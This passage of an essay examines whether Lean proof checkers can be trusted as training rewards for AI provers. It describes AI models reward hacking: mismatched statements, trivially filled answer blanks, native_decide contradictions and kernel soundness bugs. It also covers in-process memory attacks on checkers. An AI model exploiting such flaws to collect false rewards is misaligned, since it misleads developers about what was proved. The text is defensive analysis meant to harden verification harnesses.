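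Listing axioms wouldn't have helped with Rute's example, because a proof that 1 × 0 = 0 needs no suspicious axiom. Thomas Zhu, another participant in Rute's thread, described a fault in Lean 4.19.0 that could make the listing command overlook axioms after an earlier error. Vamshi and Yang accordingly present their audit as a check on axioms, not as an independent validation of the proofs.

### How SafeVerify and Comparator compare theorems

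A more direct remedy is to compile the assigned statement separately and compare the result with what the model proved. GasStationManager had already written a tool, SafeVerify, to do this. Rute's thread describes how it works as follows.

1. It takes two compiled files. The target file contains the assigned statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the submission contains the model's version.
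2. It runs the submission's declarations through the kernel again, which removes anything that the submitted code slipped in without a check.
3. It looks for each target theorem in the submission and compares the two types, which in Lean means comparing the statements.
4. It lists the axioms behind each theorem and accepts only Lean's three standard ones.

Rute's example fails at the third step. The two statements look identical in print, but the target contains addition and the submission contains multiplication. An extra assumption introduced as a variable also fails there, because it becomes part of the compiled statement. The `apply?` proof fails because the theorem either is missing after the recheck or depends on `sorryAx`.

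Mario Carneiro, who wrote the independent checker lean4lean, read SafeVerify's code and noticed that it trusted any files that the submission imported. Someone who controlled an imported file could put false declarations in it, and SafeVerify would not check them. GasStationManager agreed but had built the tool for a website where each submission was a single file. GasStationManager also ran SafeVerify on the published miniF2F solutions of another model, Kimina-Prover. All passed except 11 that relied on compiled code, whose results Lean accepts through an additional axiom.

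Comparator follows the same plan with stronger defences. Its developer, Henrik Böving, explained the design in reply to questions from Rute (2025) in *FRO's new verifier*, another thread on the chat server. He assumes that the submission may be "arbitrarily evil". A compiled Lean file contains memory addresses (pointers) that a program follows without checking them when it loads the file. A carefully corrupted file might therefore take control of the checker and make it falsely report that the proof passed.

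To prevent this, Comparator never loads the submission's compiled file. A separate, sandboxed program loads it and writes out the contents in a plain format, which Comparator reads. An attacker who took over that program could only send Comparator different contents, which would still have to pass every check.

Comparator has to compare definitions to catch a cheat such as changing a constant's value from 2025 to 15, because the theorem's term would mention the same constant in both files. Böving said that the code was only 176 lines without the extra guards.

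| Failure | lean4checker alone | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation or an instance changes the statement | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The theorem is missing from the compiled file | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The proof uses a forbidden axiom | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Submitted code inserts a theorem without a kernel check | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| An imported file contains false declarations | Caught if it rechecks imports | Missed in the May 2025 version | Caught |
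| Submitted code attacks the machine while compiling | No protection | No protection | Contained if the sandbox holds |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues disagree with part of this, writing that Comparator does not address the `apply?` bug because the bug operated below the level of tactics. Böving's account is more convincing, because Comparator looks for the theorem in the exported file regardless of whether Lean reported success. If the theorem is absent, Comparator cannot accept the proof, and if it is present but depends on `sorryAx`, the axiom check rejects it.

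A model can also exploit an assignment that leaves part of the statement blank. Some problems ask a model to decide whether a conjecture is true by filling in a blank definition with the answer and proving that the conjecture is equivalent to it. Instead of filling in true or false, the model can fill in the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial because any statement is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation for Comparator gives this example using the Riemann hypothesis and requires an additional check, possibly by a person, of every answer filled into such a blank.

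The guarantee also depends on how people run the tool. The organiser must not have compiled the submission earlier on the same machine, because the submitted code could have altered the trusted statement. The sandbox has a known vulnerability, which a setting in the recommended command guards against. According to the documentation, Linux 7.1 should contain the fix.

### Whether engineers can fix the harness once

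One reply is that all these cases are ordinary engineering errors. Developers trusted the wrong part of Lean or compared the wrong things, and they can stop doing so. Nobody found a flaw in the idea of checking proofs. Rute argued in May 2025 that such problems would become rare if the community agreed on good standards, unless someone found an ingenious exploit such as a true kernel bug. He thought the standards shouldn't be too hard to create.

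Later work has partly supported him. By that October, Böving had a working version of Comparator, and he said it blocked the known exploits that Rute listed, except where an organiser chose to permit compiled code. The benchmark *lean eval* has since adopted Comparator to check submissions, and it keeps the assigned statement in files that the solver is not supposed to edit. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks students' proofs, now uses Comparator to confirm its verdicts instead of relying on its own checks alone.

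A short program can determine definitively whether two compiled statements are identical and whether a file contains a given theorem, because both are finite comparisons. No such program exists for deciding whether an essay is persuasive or a set of tests is thorough. Developers can therefore largely ensure that the first premise holds, namely that the checker verified the assigned theorem.

But a good tool helps only if people use it. The LongCat team's surge came after both the `apply?` discussion and the first descriptions of Comparator. The Lean server they describe ran version 4.15, which predates the fix for the `apply?` bug, and they wrote their own syntax check instead of comparing compiled statements.

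Developers might avoid the stricter tool partly because it is slow. In the October 2025 thread, Böving reported that Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a solution to an Erdős problem, partly because it also rechecks proofs from the library. Jannis Limperg, who had built a faster checker, explained that graphics processors sit idle while a training run waits for results, which wastes a lot of money. Böving declined to add a fast mode because he wanted a pass from the official tool to have one clear meaning. Rute agreed that the official tool should stay strict but warned that, without a good fast checker, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's front end.

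Running Comparator during training takes a lot of compute, but it is feasible. Suppose a training update uses 8,000 attempts and 30% of them compile. Comparator needs to check only those 2,400, which would take about 13 hours on one core at 20 seconds each, or about a minute on 1,000 cores. Developers could reduce the time further by treating trusted library theorems as axioms, a shortcut that Böving described but discouraged in the official tool.

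They could also use a fast check to assign rewards and run the strict tool on a random sample of the accepted proofs, much as Rute proposed. If 1% of accepted proofs were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. In the LongCat case, where 71% of the hacking model's accepted proofs failed inspection, a sample of ten would have been more than enough. A model could still earn false rewards, but the developers would learn within a few updates that something was wrong.

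A sample checked with Comparator reveals only the failures that Comparator can detect. As a second defence against unknown failures, GasStationManager asked language models to read proofs without access to Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both identified the faulty line in the miniF2F proof with `apply?`. They then rejected a long proof by the same prover because they couldn't follow its chained tactics, although the proof checkers had accepted it. Language models used this way are too unreliable to decide the reward, but they might help developers choose which proofs to examine.

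## Which axioms a proof may use, and when compiled code is trusted

Comparing compiled statements shows which theorem a model proved, but not which axioms the proof assumed. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so the harness designer has to decide which ones to allow.

### Lean's three standard axioms

Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms, which The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* states formally.

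- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. For example, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" hold for the same numbers, so a proof can replace either with the other.
- `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any type that has at least one. A mathematician who knows that an equation has a solution can then write "let x be a solution" without having a way to find it. Lean's library also uses this axiom to derive the law of excluded middle, under which every proposition is either true or false.
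- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, which treat related objects as one. If two numbers count as related when they differ by 12, as on a clock, the axiom makes 1 and 13 the same position.

Mathematicians use these principles all the time, usually without naming them.

### What an added axiom can do

A user can declare more axioms, and Lean can't check whether they are consistent with the others. In an example from The Lean Language Reference, one line declares False as an axiom and the next uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

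Other bad axioms look reasonable. Reversing [1, 2, 3] and then doubling each item gives [6, 4, 2], and so does doubling first. A programmer might therefore add an axiom that the order never matters when one function works on lists of any type, as reversal does, and the other is applied to each item. But `Classical.choice` allows a definition of such a list function, f, that returns an empty list when the items are natural numbers and leaves other lists unchanged. If a list contains one string, and a second function turns that string into the number 42, then applying f last gives an empty list, while applying it first gives [42]. The axiom makes these results equal, which is a contradiction.

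The `sorry` placeholder takes no ingenuity to use and is easy to miss in a lemma that the main theorem cites. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside an accepted theorem, but The Lean Language Reference warns that the mark appears even when something the theorem depends on contains `sorry`.

Sometimes the problem file itself contains the unwanted axiom. If a benchmark declares its statement as an axiom, a model can "prove" the statement by citing it. Automatic checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced 199 findings about axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of 325 problems, and none in the 12 other dataset versions they audited. They also warn that when a statement is followed by `sorry`, later code can cite it as if it were proved. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without letting later code cite it.

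Rute noted in his May 2025 proposal for a better checker that added axioms also have legitimate uses, and that some problems in the benchmark CombiBench included them at the time. For example, a mathematician might declare an unproved conjecture as an axiom to explore its consequences. The results are then conditional on the conjecture, but a harness that gives them full reward treats them as unconditional.

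### What an axiom report shows

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the theorem relies on a lemma that contains `sorry`, even indirectly, the list includes `sorryAx`. The Lean Language Reference advises users to check that the list contains no axioms other than the three standard ones.

The axiom report lists the axioms a proof uses but can't establish that they are true or consistent. It leaves out assumptions in the theorem's statement, so the report for a theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis holds" may list only the standard axioms. The report also doesn't show that a file has redefined a symbol, as in Rute's proof that 1 + 0 = 0.

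Rute argued that a strict checker shouldn't rely on Lean's command for reporting axioms, because the command is part of Lean's user interface and may contain bugs. Comparator instead exports the proof and then checks its axioms.

### How native_decide brings in the compiler

Some theorems can be proved by calculation, such as checking that none of several million arrangements satisfies a condition. A user can write a procedure that returns true or false and ask Lean to run it. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel confirms the answer by working through the procedure's definition. This requires no extra axiom, but it can be very slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it and, according to Lean's documentation, adds the result as an axiom. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the compiler and the runtime software become part of the trusted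 computing base.

Many Lean functions have a logical definition, which proofs use, and a separate, faster implementation, which compiled programs use. An annotation tells the compiler to use the implementation in place of the definition, and nobody has to prove that the two agree. If they disagree on even one input x, a user can prove f(x) = a from the definition and f(x) = b with `native_decide`, which is a contradiction because a and b are different values.

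People have found several such disagreements. In *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, Irving (2025) reported that for the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the kernel correctly gave 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code gave 1. Henrik Böving posted a fix within five hours. When another user reported a different contradiction that December, Eric Wieser renamed the discussion to attract less attention, saying that `native_decide` was "well-known to have soundness bugs". In *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, a thread started by Rute (2025), Robin Arnez defined a compiler bug as something that lets the tactic prove False under otherwise sound conditions. By that definition, anyone who allows the tactic is trusting the whole compiler to have no bugs.

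Until 2026, axiom reports gave little information about these calculations because they listed the same general axiom about compiled results for all of them. In May 2025, Kyle Miller explained that the tactic named the calculation and wrote a lemma citing that axiom, and that the kernel then ran the compiled code while checking the lemma. The same month, Mario Carneiro showed that a file could privately tell the compiler to replace one definition with another, prove False, and still produce a report that listed only the general axiom. Printing the definitions involved didn't reveal the substitution either.

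In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a more informative design, which arrived in Lean 4.29. The tactic now runs the calculation itself and adds a separate axiom for that result. The axiom's name includes the theorem and the tactic that produced it, and a user can click the name to find the relevant line. This makes an audit much easier but does not make the compiled calculation more reliable.

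### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of the theorem that ran to 13 million lines. That September, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" short enough to fit in a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks. The company found the underlying flaw while experimenting with code review using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains.

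The flaw was in a library function that extracts part of a string. If a program asked for one byte at a position enormously far past the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. One could therefore prove that the extract was empty using Lean's ordinary evaluation, and that it contained text using `native_decide`. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction, as any other statement would have.

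The axiom report for the short "proof" listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Anyone who followed Lean's advice to look for extra axioms would have seen that it relied on compiled code. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reports that the checks on Anthropic's long proof found only the standard axioms. A harness that allowed only those three would accept the long proof and reject the short one.

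Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a bug in the kernel. The kernel received a false axiom and correctly derived a conclusion from it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, by contrast, exploited a missing check in the kernel itself. A strict axiom list can't stop that kind of proof, because the kernel accepts the false step without an extra axiom.

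Lean's developers merged a fix for the string function's unsafe memory access about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it. But the flaw had affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and training teams often stay on old versions. If a harness on one of those versions allowed `native_decide`, a model that discovered the trick could earn the reward for every theorem it received, true or false.

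### Choosing a list of permitted axioms

The obvious response is to allow only the three standard axioms, as SafeVerify does. Comparator checks proofs against whatever list the organiser supplies. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe Comparator's list as conservative and say that it excludes `native_decide`. They recommend that other harnesses ban the tactic or restrict it carefully. Another reason to limit `native_decide` is that it prevents a full independent check of the proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, external checkers can't check the tactic's calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

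A strict list of allowed axioms is harder to work with in some subjects than in others. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that banning the tactic from his project was "very cheap for me" because the proof is conceptual. The 11 Kimina-Prover solutions that SafeVerify rejected show that some competition proofs use compiled code.

Allowing only the standard axioms is likely to be a greater drawback in software verification, which often involves binary numbers of a fixed length. Lean's tactic `bv_decide` can pass such a problem to a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a large set of true-or-false conditions. The solver returns a certificate, which compiled Lean code checks. As Kim Morrison pointed out in Breitner's thread, users have to trust the code that checks the certificate, but not the solver. The Lean Language Reference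 describes such uses as generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and the developers have reviewed it. With `native_decide`, by contrast, the author of the proof chooses which procedure to run. A check that allows only the standard axioms rejects proofs that use either tactic.

Lean users have suggested compromises. In February 2025 Carneiro proposed reporting every substituted implementation that a calculation uses, so that users could approve some of them, such as those behind natural-number arithmetic. Rute thought a version of `native_decide` without known exploits would be a better start than formally verifying the entire compiler. Both ideas would block many deliberate tricks, but a list that approved all official implementations would have allowed the string function, because it belonged to Lean's own library.

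A list of permitted axioms can also allow more than it appears to. In January 2026, Lean users discussed the settings for an independent check of mathlib, which allowed the three standard axioms and one called `Lean.trustCompiler`. The settings seemed to exclude the `native_decide` tactic because they left out the axiom it cited directly, but Robin Arnez pointed out that this axiom could be derived from `Lean.trustCompiler`. In the newer design, every calculation has its own axiom with a generated name. A harness that allows any axiom whose name fits the pattern would also need to confirm that the tactic created it. Otherwise, a model could declare a false axiom with a similar name.

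The strict list is the better default for training. Some valid proofs go unrewarded under it, but if a looser list admits a single contradiction, a model can use it to earn the reward on every problem. When a task needs heavy calculation, the developer can run the calculation in the kernel and accept the delay, or allow `bv_decide` as the only exception and audit the proofs that use it.

### Whether the theory itself is consistent

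Even the strict list depends on Lean's logic and its three axioms being consistent. The Lean Language Reference describes the axioms as "known to be consistent", but that knowledge depends on some other theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, because it contains enough arithmetic. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but the stronger theory's consistency is then in question for the same reason.

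If Lean is consistent, any proof that its whole theory is consistent will need at least one assumption that Lean itself can't prove. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reported progress on describing Lean's type theory inside Lean and proving facts about it. In August 2026 de Moura wrote that the project's consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define natural numbers, lists and much else.

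For many safety claims, though, consistency is all that the theory has to provide. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, consider statements of the form "no run of this program ever violates the rule". Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given input x, has broken the rule within s steps. Anyone can settle a particular case by running the program for s steps. The safety claim covers all of them:

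Safe(P) = for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

Now suppose that a theory T proves Safe(P), but the claim is false.

1. Since the claim is false, there is an input x₀ on which P breaks the rule within some number of steps, s₀.
2. Running P on x₀ for s₀ steps is a finite calculation. T contains basic arithmetic, so it can prove the result of any such calculation, including Viol(P, x₀, s₀).
3. T also proves Safe(P), which implies that Viol(P, x₀, s₀) is false.
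4. T therefore proves a contradiction, so it is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, every safety claim of this form that it proves is true, even if T contains a false axiom. But the axiom in the Trail of Bits case led to a contradiction, because it conflicted with a calculation that Lean could carry out by other means.

The argument doesn't extend to claims that something will eventually happen. By Gödel's theorem, if a theory T is consistent, it stays consistent with the added axiom "T is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in T will eventually find one, but the search never ends. Trusting a proof that a program will finish requires the stronger assumption that the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

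Kang and Kim argue that it is better to rely on the consistency of T than on a new safety claim for each program, because every proof in T shares that single assumption, which they say people have studied for a century. That history applies more directly to the standard theories of arithmetic and sets than to Lean's much younger type theory. Still, thousands of users work in Lean's theory, and a contradiction in it would concern all of them, while a flaw in one company's new program may go unnoticed by everyone else.

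An inconsistency would be a different kind of failure from a software bug. De Moura called the Collatz flaw "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The developers could fix it by making the kernel follow the existing rules, and any kernel that followed them correctly would have rejected the false proof. If the rules themselves were contradictory, every correct kernel would accept proofs of false statements, and adding more checkers wouldn't help. Lean's developers would have to change the logic, and mathematicians would have to find out which of their theorems could still be proved.

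## Whether the checker itself accepts only valid proofs

A strict list of axioms protects the reward only if the kernel is sound, and a single accepted proof of False would show that the kernel is unsound.

In December 2025, Rute wrote that an AI might make a bad proof look believable by exploiting quirks of Lean, or even a true soundness bug, but that this had been "rare so far". In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search for proofs of False using expert tips. Claude found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The tips differed between the systems, so the counts are weak evidence of which kernel is better built.

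It was also weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sound. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the software around it.

### Attacks from inside the kernel's process

Whether a bug matters to a training harness depends partly on where the untrusted code runs. If a submission runs in the same process as the kernel, the two share memory, and the submission can pass objects to the kernel that no ordinary Lean file could create.

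*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) gives an example. Hanson's file built a negative number in memory and labelled it as a natural number. The kernel's fast routines for natural-number arithmetic then contradicted each other, because they found the number neither less than or equal to a certain large value nor greater than it. The file used this contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the axiom report listed only `propext`. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the file.

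Comparator rejected it, because in the exported text the malformed object became an ordinary number, for which the proof no longer worked.

GasStationManager patched SafeVerify within hours but thought the kernel also had a bug, arguing that if it has special routines for natural numbers, they should be robust. Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, replied that the number was incidental, because a malicious file can corrupt any object the kernel relies on and the kernel can't check every memory address it follows. He described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes its user is "kind and well intended", and he suspected that similar attacks would work on Rocq.

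Böving's position is sensible engineering, but it narrows what soundness means. At best, the kernel accepts only valid proofs when its input is well formed, and another program has to guarantee that it is. In a training pipeline, the export step does this, so a harness that skips it can't rely on the kernel's soundness.

Exploiting the first of the summer's bugs also required sharing memory with the kernel. According to Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel could accept an opaque definition, one whose contents Lean keeps hidden from later proofs, even if it contained an undeclared variable. A malicious program in the kernel's process could use this to prove False. Lean's developers pointed out that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that Comparator was unaffected.

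### The Collatz case

The next bug got past Comparator. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean reported that it used no axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

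The kernel bug involved inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This type is nested because it appears inside another type, the list. To handle a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Some types also have a phantom parameter, which none of their contents use. The auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked the expressions users supplied for them. A user could supply a badly formed expression and use it to derive a contradiction.

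Nanoda did check that expression, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection takes one part from a structure, such as the first number from a pair, and records the name of the structure's type. Nanoda did not verify that name. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's account, in which the old nanoda accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected.

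Jeremy Chen reported the bug in nanoda, and Bailey's project fixed it, a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. The false proof therefore passed a week-old version of nanoda but not the current one. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that strong models had recently become able to find such bugs, which would explain why both were found at about the same time.

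On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it that day in version 4.32.2. In the release notes, Lean's developers (2026) warned that attackers could exploit the bug even through Comparator and urged anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too. A malicious program had to create the bad definition, because Lean's elaborator would have rejected it in ordinary source code. But the definition survived export, so rerunning the kernel in a clean process didn't help.

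*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security notice sent to a public mailing list on 2 August, listed every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected. If that is right, the bug was already in the kernel in March, when Claude found no proof of False there. The notice is less reliable on other points. It says that no stable release contained the fix, though version 4.32.2 had come out five days earlier. But Brossard also separately built an apparent proof that 0 = 1, using no axioms, which passed Lean's own rechecking tool. He quoted de Moura's reaction to the bug: "This is going to keep happening."

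### The rest of the summer's bugs

De Moura's prediction soon proved correct. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, included three more soundness fixes, and version 4.33.1 added another three on 21 August. The table counts each bug once, under the first release that fixed it. A dash means the answer is unclear from the release notes.

| Bug | First fixed in | Found by | Affects Comparator with Lean's kernel alone | Effect on nanoda |
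|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray variable in an opaque definition | 4.32.1 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No | – |
| Unchecked phantom parameter | 4.32.2 | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes | Lacked this bug, but an old version had another |
| Fault in the module system | 4.33.0 | – | No | – |
| Clash with the kernel's internal names | 4.33.0 | – | No | – |
| Type wrongly classed as not a proposition because of its universe level | 4.33.0 | – | Yes | – |
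| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | – | Caught the false proofs |
| Faulty test for propositions | 4.33.1 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | – | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflow in a memory counter | 4.33.1 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | – | Unaffected |

According to the notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), some of the bugs can be exploited only by a malicious program running in the kernel's own process, while others survive export and so affect Comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda. The notes also list another change as a possible soundness fix.

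The three August bugs went wrong in quite different ways, as Lean's (2026) notes for 4.33.1 describe.

The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so if it had matched a with b and b with c, it accepted a and c as equal even if a direct test would have rejected them. Each of these matches was correct, but the result now depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. Someone could use this to make the kernel generate a recursor, the rule for reasoning step by step about an inductive type, whose stated type disagreed with how it calculated. An OpenAI agent built two separate false proofs from this bug.

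The faulty test for propositions involved proof irrelevance, Lean's rule that all proofs of the same proposition are equal. Because of this rule, Lean must stop anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and since the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel checked whether a type was a proposition before allowing an extraction. If the calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not a proposition and allowed the extraction, when it should have rejected the expression. A copy of the old test also remained in another part of the kernel and had to be fixed separately.

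The counter overflow was a bug in Lean's runtime, the software that manages a program while it runs, and not in its logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. The counter had 32 bits, and a big enough file could make it wrap around. Lean might then reuse memory that the kernel still needed. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could exploit this to prove False.

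Checking proofs also depended on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. Lean's portable Linux releases had included an old version with bugs that could give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean now requires a newer one. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel because it is small therefore also trusts a memory manager and an arithmetic library outside the kernel.

The release notes for Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, list the three August bugs again and credit AI adversarial testing with finding all of them. Lean's developers say in the notes that each bug needs a deliberately constructed input, so the bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for a project that only compiles its own code (Lean, 2026). That should reassure mathematicians working on their own proofs, but it is less reassuring for an AI developer, whose model is an untrusted source and may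 submit thousands of files an hour.

The developers also added checks that might stop bugs they don't yet know about. The kernel used to install the recursors it generated without examining them. It now checks their types and confirms that their calculations agree with those types. By default, it also refuses to compute natural numbers larger than 128 MB, which still allows numbers with more than 300 million digits. These checks are useful, but the July fixes had also come with hardening, which did not remove Selsam's three bugs.

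This record does not include the Trail of Bits flaw, which its finders say is not a kernel soundness issue. All eight bugs were fixed, but a training team that stays on an old version of Lean still has that version's soundness bugs.

### Whether several kernels make each other reliable

De Moura argues that several independent kernels converge on correctness. When two checkers disagree about a file, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement leads developers to a bug. After fixing it, they can keep the file as a test for every other checker.

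The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers with invalid proofs that they should reject. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, for example, supplies a false recursion rule for the natural numbers. A correct checker constructs its own rule and compares it with the one in the file. A faulty checker might compare the file's rule with itself and accept a proof of False. Once someone has thought of this mistake, anyone developing a checker can test for it in seconds.

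Additional checkers greatly reduce the chance that random errors let an invalid proof through. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both accept a given invalid proof with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Much of that benefit disappears if the checkers share mistakes. Suppose that in one of ten cases where the first checker errs, the second errs for the same reason. The joint rate is then about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than if their errors were independent. Lean's checkers do share mistakes. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Mario Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but it accepted the false proof that used the faulty test for propositions. Lean's developers believe lean4lean doesn't have this second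 bug.

The comparison with random errors fails when someone is searching for a proof that every checker accepts. The risk then depends on whether any invalid proof passes all the checkers and whether the searcher can find it, not on how likely a random invalid proof is to pass.

A false proof can pass both Lean's kernel and nanoda only if their bugs apply to the same false step. Each checker examines the whole proof, so if the exploits were in separate steps, each checker would reject the step that relied on the other's bug. The Collatz proof met this condition because Lean's kernel had skipped a check. When one checker skips a check, an attacker can put anything in the unchecked part that the other checker wrongly accepts. Before nanoda's fix, such a proof could in principle have passed Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean.

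A second checker still makes exploits much harder to learn through trial and error. When both checkers must accept a proof, an exploit that fools only one gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Suppose a model finds an exploit for each checker once in 10,000 attempts, independently. It would fool both in the same attempt once in 100 million attempts, or about once in 12,500 updates at 8,000 attempts per update. With one checker, it would find the exploit in most updates.

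That estimate doesn't apply to a model that can read both checkers' source code and plan an attack. Such a model could look for something one checker fails to check, then search the other for a bug it could exploit there. Kumar's proof shows that flaws in two checkers can be combined this way, although the public accounts don't establish how much of the plan came from the model.

De Moura concluded after the Collatz case that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. This seems right, since independent checkers make a false acceptance rarer and most individual bugs easier to notice. But the checkers converge only after people find the bugs, and a model in training may find one first.

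### Whether the kernel should do less

Another response is to give the kernel less to do. Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, discussed the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that a monstrous new one might turn up tomorrow, but he thought the case held lessons about how people build kernels.

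Lean's kernel directly supports inductive types and recursive functions. At least three of the summer's eight bugs involved the code for inductive types. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, instead has a kernel of about 500 lines that starts from a few simple rules, and the rest is derived from them. For example, a library constructs a recursive function from simpler parts and proves that the function satisfies the equations the user wrote. If the library has a bug, the construction fails and the user gets an error, whereas the same bug inside a kernel might produce a false theorem.

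Systems like Lean do more in the kernel partly because their users want to calculate inside proofs. Their kernels can confirm a result by running the definition, whereas HOL Light has to justify the calculation one logical step at a time, which can be slow. Lean also keeps complete proof terms, and putting more rules in the kernel keeps those terms shorter. Paulson's preferred design therefore has drawbacks, though they probably matter less now that AI systems can write long, tedious proofs.

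The small-kernel systems have another weakness when the author of a proof is untrusted. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares the two main designs. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a system produces a proof that a separate program can check. In the LCF architecture, which HOL Light and Isabelle use, the programming language lets only the kernel create values of the type "theorem", so the system needn't store proofs. But this protection depends on the programming language, and untrusted code runs in the same process as the kernel, which makes attacks like Hanson's possible. For training, the best design would combine a small set of rules with proofs that can be exported to a separate checker.

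Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models does something close to this for Lean's inductive types, translating them into simpler forms that other software can check. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs based on the equality bug. An attacker who needs a complicated inductive type would have to get a false proof past the kernel and also find a false step that survives translation.

Paulson doubted that a separate checker would convince sceptics, since it is "still a great heap of computer code". He wanted proofs that a person could read, with the intermediate claims written out, partly because a readable proof can reveal a wrong definition. Reading proofs works for a few pages of mathematics but helps little with the output of a training run.

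### Proving that the checker is correct

Someone could instead prove that the checker is sound. Kumar helped do this for HOL Light's logic, in work that led to a verified proof assistant called Candle.

1. The researchers define what each statement of the logic means, using set theory.
2. They prove that every rule of the logic leads from true statements to true statements.
3. They prove that the kernel's functions create theorems only by following those rules.
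4. They write the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so that the guarantee extends from the source code to the machine code that runs.

At the third stage, the researchers would probably have found a missing check like the one in the Collatz case, because they could not have proved that the function followed the rules. This proof has to cover every input, including strange ones where testing can miss a bug.

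The proof still depends on assumptions that could fail. The researchers checked it in HOL4, another proof assistant, so a bug in HOL4 could undermine it. Gödel's theorem also requires them to assume more than HOL Light's own logic can prove, and they have to trust the hardware. These are much better to trust than an unverified kernel, because thousands of false proofs in training can't change them.

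Kumar also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Max, one of the two people who bet on whether a false proof will survive review, says that Kumar used the Collatz bug to help launch a company that relies on Candle. The bug was real regardless of his motives, and no equivalent attack on Candle appears in accounts of the case. But Lean has attracted far more attention from people with strong models, so the absence of a known attack on Candle is weak evidence by itself, and its proof of soundness is a better reason to trust it.

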